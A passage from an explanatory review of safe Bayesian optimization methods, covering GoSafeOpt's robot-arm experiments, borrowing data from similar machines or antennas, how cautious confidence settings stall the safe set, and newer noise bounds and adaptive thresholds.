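The engineer has to know L_x and Ξ and measure the robot's full state. The safety condition must also concern the worst moment of a test, such as the smallest distance to a wall. A limit on a running total, such as energy used, doesn't qualify, because the risky controller and the backup could each stay within the limit but exceed it together. The method also doesn't help when a test cannot be interrupted, as with a drug that a patient has already swallowed.

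Under these assumptions, every test is safe with probability at least 1 − δ. The guarantee of finding the optimum is weaker, because it requires the optimum to become reachable from the safe set after a finite number of tests and gives no useful limit on that number. The global stage also chooses the controller with the most uncertain safety, whatever its likely performance, so it may run many tests in poor regions.

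The experiments used a robot arm with seven joints:

| Task | Parameters tuned | Runs | Safe tests with GoSafeOpt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position (simulation) | 2 | 20 runs of 200 tests | 99.9% |
| Follow a path (simulation) | 4 | 20 runs of 200 tests | 100% |
| Follow a path near a wall (real arm) | 3 | 3 runs of 50 tests | 100% |

The first task gives the clearest evidence that GoSafeOpt can cross a gap, because a grid search in simulation had shown that the safe region was in separate pieces. SafeOpt hardly improved on its seed, which was already close to the best setting in its own piece. GoSafeOpt reached the other piece and came within 0.007 of the best value in the grid search. Its 99.9% safety rate means that about four of 4,000 tests were unsafe. These occurred during local exploration, when GoSafeOpt works like SafeOpt, so they were not failures of the backups.

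In the second task, GoSafeOpt did considerably better than a version of SafeOpt designed for more parameters. Constraint-weighted EI performed about as well as GoSafeOpt but made more than 15 unsafe tests on average.

On the real arm, Sukhija and colleagues scaled the manufacturer's stiffness settings by a factor of 0 to 1.2 in each direction. GoSafeOpt chose 1.2 in the two directions that mattered for the path, and the arm followed the path more accurately than with the manufacturer's settings. GoSafeOpt also beat the SafeOpt variant, but nobody has shown that this task has separate safe regions. To save tests, Sukhija and colleagues suggest starting the global stage before local exploration has finished. A jump can then also land on a setting that SafeOpt would have reached later.

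### Borrowing data from a similar machine

Data from another machine can also lead a search across a gap, without any need to interrupt tests. Li and colleagues assume that an engineer already has many measurements from a related task, such as an earlier engine or a simulation. In their main method, the new machine's safety function is the old one plus a difference:

g_new(x) = g_old(x) + difference(x)

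Each part has its own GP, and the search certifies inputs by the usual lower confidence bound. Suppose the old data show a margin of 1.0 at a distant input, and the difference at that input has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.3. With β = 2, the lower bound for the new machine is 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4, so the input is certified even though the new machine has never run near it. If the standard deviation were 0.6, the lower bound would be −0.2 and the input would not be certified.

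The method thus doesn't need a safe path, but it relies on an assumption about how similar the machines are. If the model underestimates the difference, it may certify a region as safe that is unsafe on the new machine.

Li and colleagues tested this on six problems, including two with real engine data. They used 100 to 500 measurements from the old task and 10 or 20 initial ones from the new task. With the same number of tests, their methods were about as safe as ordinary safe active learning, and they generally covered more of the safe region and modelled the new machine more accurately. However, in the three problems where they could track separate regions, they kept only cases in which each safe region had a safe counterpart in the old task. The experiments also did not test whether the methods found a better optimum.

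*Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization*, from February 2026, applies a similar idea to mobile phone antennas. Its method, CoSBO, tunes a new antenna's tilt with SafeOpt-MC after adding ten data points from a similar antenna. Since the new antenna has no tilt data yet, CoSBO measures similarity by comparing how the two antennas responded to changes in beam width.

In one illustrated run, the borrowed data opened three separate safe regions, and the search explored all of them. The paper doesn't measure how much larger the safe region became on average, but it measures speed in 15 simulated networks with 10 starting points each. CoSBO found the best tilt about seven tests earlier than SafeOpt-MC, which could save a week in a real network where each test takes a day. For beam width, it was only slightly ahead early in the search. The two methods performed about equally when the least similar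 antennas were the donors. For future work, the paper suggests setting a minimum similarity for donors.

### When the certificate is too cautious

Even without a gap, overestimating the Lipschitz constant on a grid can make the safe set stop growing long before it reaches the true limit. The earlier machine has a safety margin of 5 − x, so its true Lipschitz constant is 1. The table shows the highest gain that the search can certify when it starts at a gain of 1 and measurements are noiseless.

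| L used by the search | Grid step of 1 | Grid step of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.9 |
| 4 | 2 | 4.7 |
| 5 | 1 | 4.6 |

With L = 5 and a margin of 4 at the starting gain, only gains within 0.8 of it can be certified as safe, so no other gain on the coarse grid enters the safe set. The fine grid mostly solves this, but the search then needs more, smaller steps.

A large β has a similar effect because it widens the confidence interval. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, estimating the margin at one input to within 0.1 takes about β² tests at that input, which is 4 tests with β = 2 and 100 with β = 10.

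For a GP, β and the kernel work together. Suppose the only data point is a noiseless safety margin of y prior standard deviations. With a squared-exponential kernel and a prior mean of 0, the lower bound stays above 0 up to a distance of

ℓ · √(ln(1 + y²/β²))

When y is small compared with β, this distance is close to ℓy/β, so the certificate behaves roughly like a Lipschitz rule with constant β/ℓ. With y = 1, ℓ = 1 and β = 2, the distance is 0.47. Doubling β or halving ℓ reduces it to about 0.24. On a grid with step 0.25, either change would leave the seed without a certified neighbour.

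The formula also helps explain why *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* warns about combining a poor seed with cautious settings. A seed with a small margin y gives a short first step, and a large β shortens it further. The search can then stall, which is easy to mistake for convergence because the safe set stops growing in both cases.

Overconfidence, for instance from too long a lengthscale, has the opposite effect. When an appendix to *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* raises the lengthscale from 1 to 4, the search explores more but has a greater risk of unsafe tests. Sukhija and colleagues note that a larger β could have prevented the few unsafe tests in their simulation but would have changed the speed of convergence.

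### Newer bounds and adaptive thresholds

Recent papers try to find a certificate that is cautious enough without being needlessly strict. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, from December 2025, addresses the noise. The usual formulas for β assume that large errors are very rare. The paper instead draws random samples from a model of the noise and uses the largest as a limit ē for each test. After t tests,

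β ≤ B + √(ē₁² + … + ēₜ²) / √η

where η is a constant that plays the role of the noise variance in the GP. With the paper's settings for the confidence levels and one function, the formula for the number of samples gives 71 for the first test and 158 for the hundredth. In the paper's first example, the noise never exceeds 0.001, η is 0.01 and B is 1, so β is at most 1.1 after 100 tests.

In that example, the method performed about as well as the standard one. In a second example, the noise had more frequent large errors and grew with the input. There the new method's bounds made it explore more cautiously and it stayed safe, while the standard method explored further and made unsafe tests. This failure is not surprising, because the standard method had a noise limit of 10⁻⁵, although the noise already had a scale of 0.02 at an input of 0.1. The paper offers no evidence that its bounds enlarge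 the explored region.

*Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*, from April 2026, removes the need for B. An engineer specifies how to generate random functions that could plausibly describe the machine. The program generates many of them, adjusts each to fit the data, and uses their lowest and highest values at each input as the bounds.

More random functions give wider bounds, so the number of functions affects the size of the safe set. With a grid of 1,000 inputs, the standard theory requires 21,338 functions. But only 41 of these touched the bounds, and a second procedure uses this kind of information to reduce the number to 674. Using fewer functions tightened the bounds over most of the range.

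If the values at an input are roughly Gaussian, the lowest of 21,338 values lies about 4.0 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of 674 about 3.1. By the formula above, using 674 values instead of 21,338 would let the first safe set extend about 30% further when the margin is small. That is the difference between the paper's two procedures. The paper doesn't compare the size of its safe region with SafeOpt's.

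On a real Furuta pendulum, the method ran 20 tests without a violation. The safe set grew, and the best controller made the rod swing much less than the initial one did. However, the 90% probability of safety in these experiments applies to each test separately, so it gives little protection over a whole run.

*Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies*, from July 2026, lets β change during the search, using a rule from earlier work by Zhang and co-authors. The rule keeps a score u, which rises after an unsafe test and falls slightly after a safe one. With u limited to the range from 0 to 1,

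β = Φ⁻¹((1 + u)/2)

Suppose the target violation rate is 5%, the step size is 1 and u starts at 0. An unsafe test raises u to 0.95 and β to 1.96. Each safe test lowers u by 0.05, so after ten of them β is 0.60. In the example with y = 1 and ℓ = 1, the certified distance grows from 0.48 to 1.15, even if those ten tests reveal nothing new about the inputs there. After 19 safe tests β reaches 0, and the search accepts any input with at least a 50% chance of being safe. The rule prevents lasting over-caution by accepting occasional violations, which suits film recommendations better than a machine that one bad test could break.

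The paper deals with safety relative to an existing policy, for example when a new treatment must not be much worse than the standard one. Since doctors can't observe how the same patient would have done on the standard treatment, the method estimates an upper limit for that outcome and compares the new treatment with it. This makes the method more cautious still, and if the limit is too high or the tolerated difference too small, it keeps returning to the standard treatment.

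In experiments with a chemical reaction simulator and film ratings, only a few of the violations the method recorded were real. A larger tolerated difference led to fewer returns to the standard policy and better results. The paper does not measure the size of the safe region, so it is unclear how much further the search explored. The method also becomes stricter as more limits are estimated. If the user accepts violations in 5% of tests and each limit has a 1% chance of being wrong, the target violation rate must be about 4% with one limit and about 1% with four.
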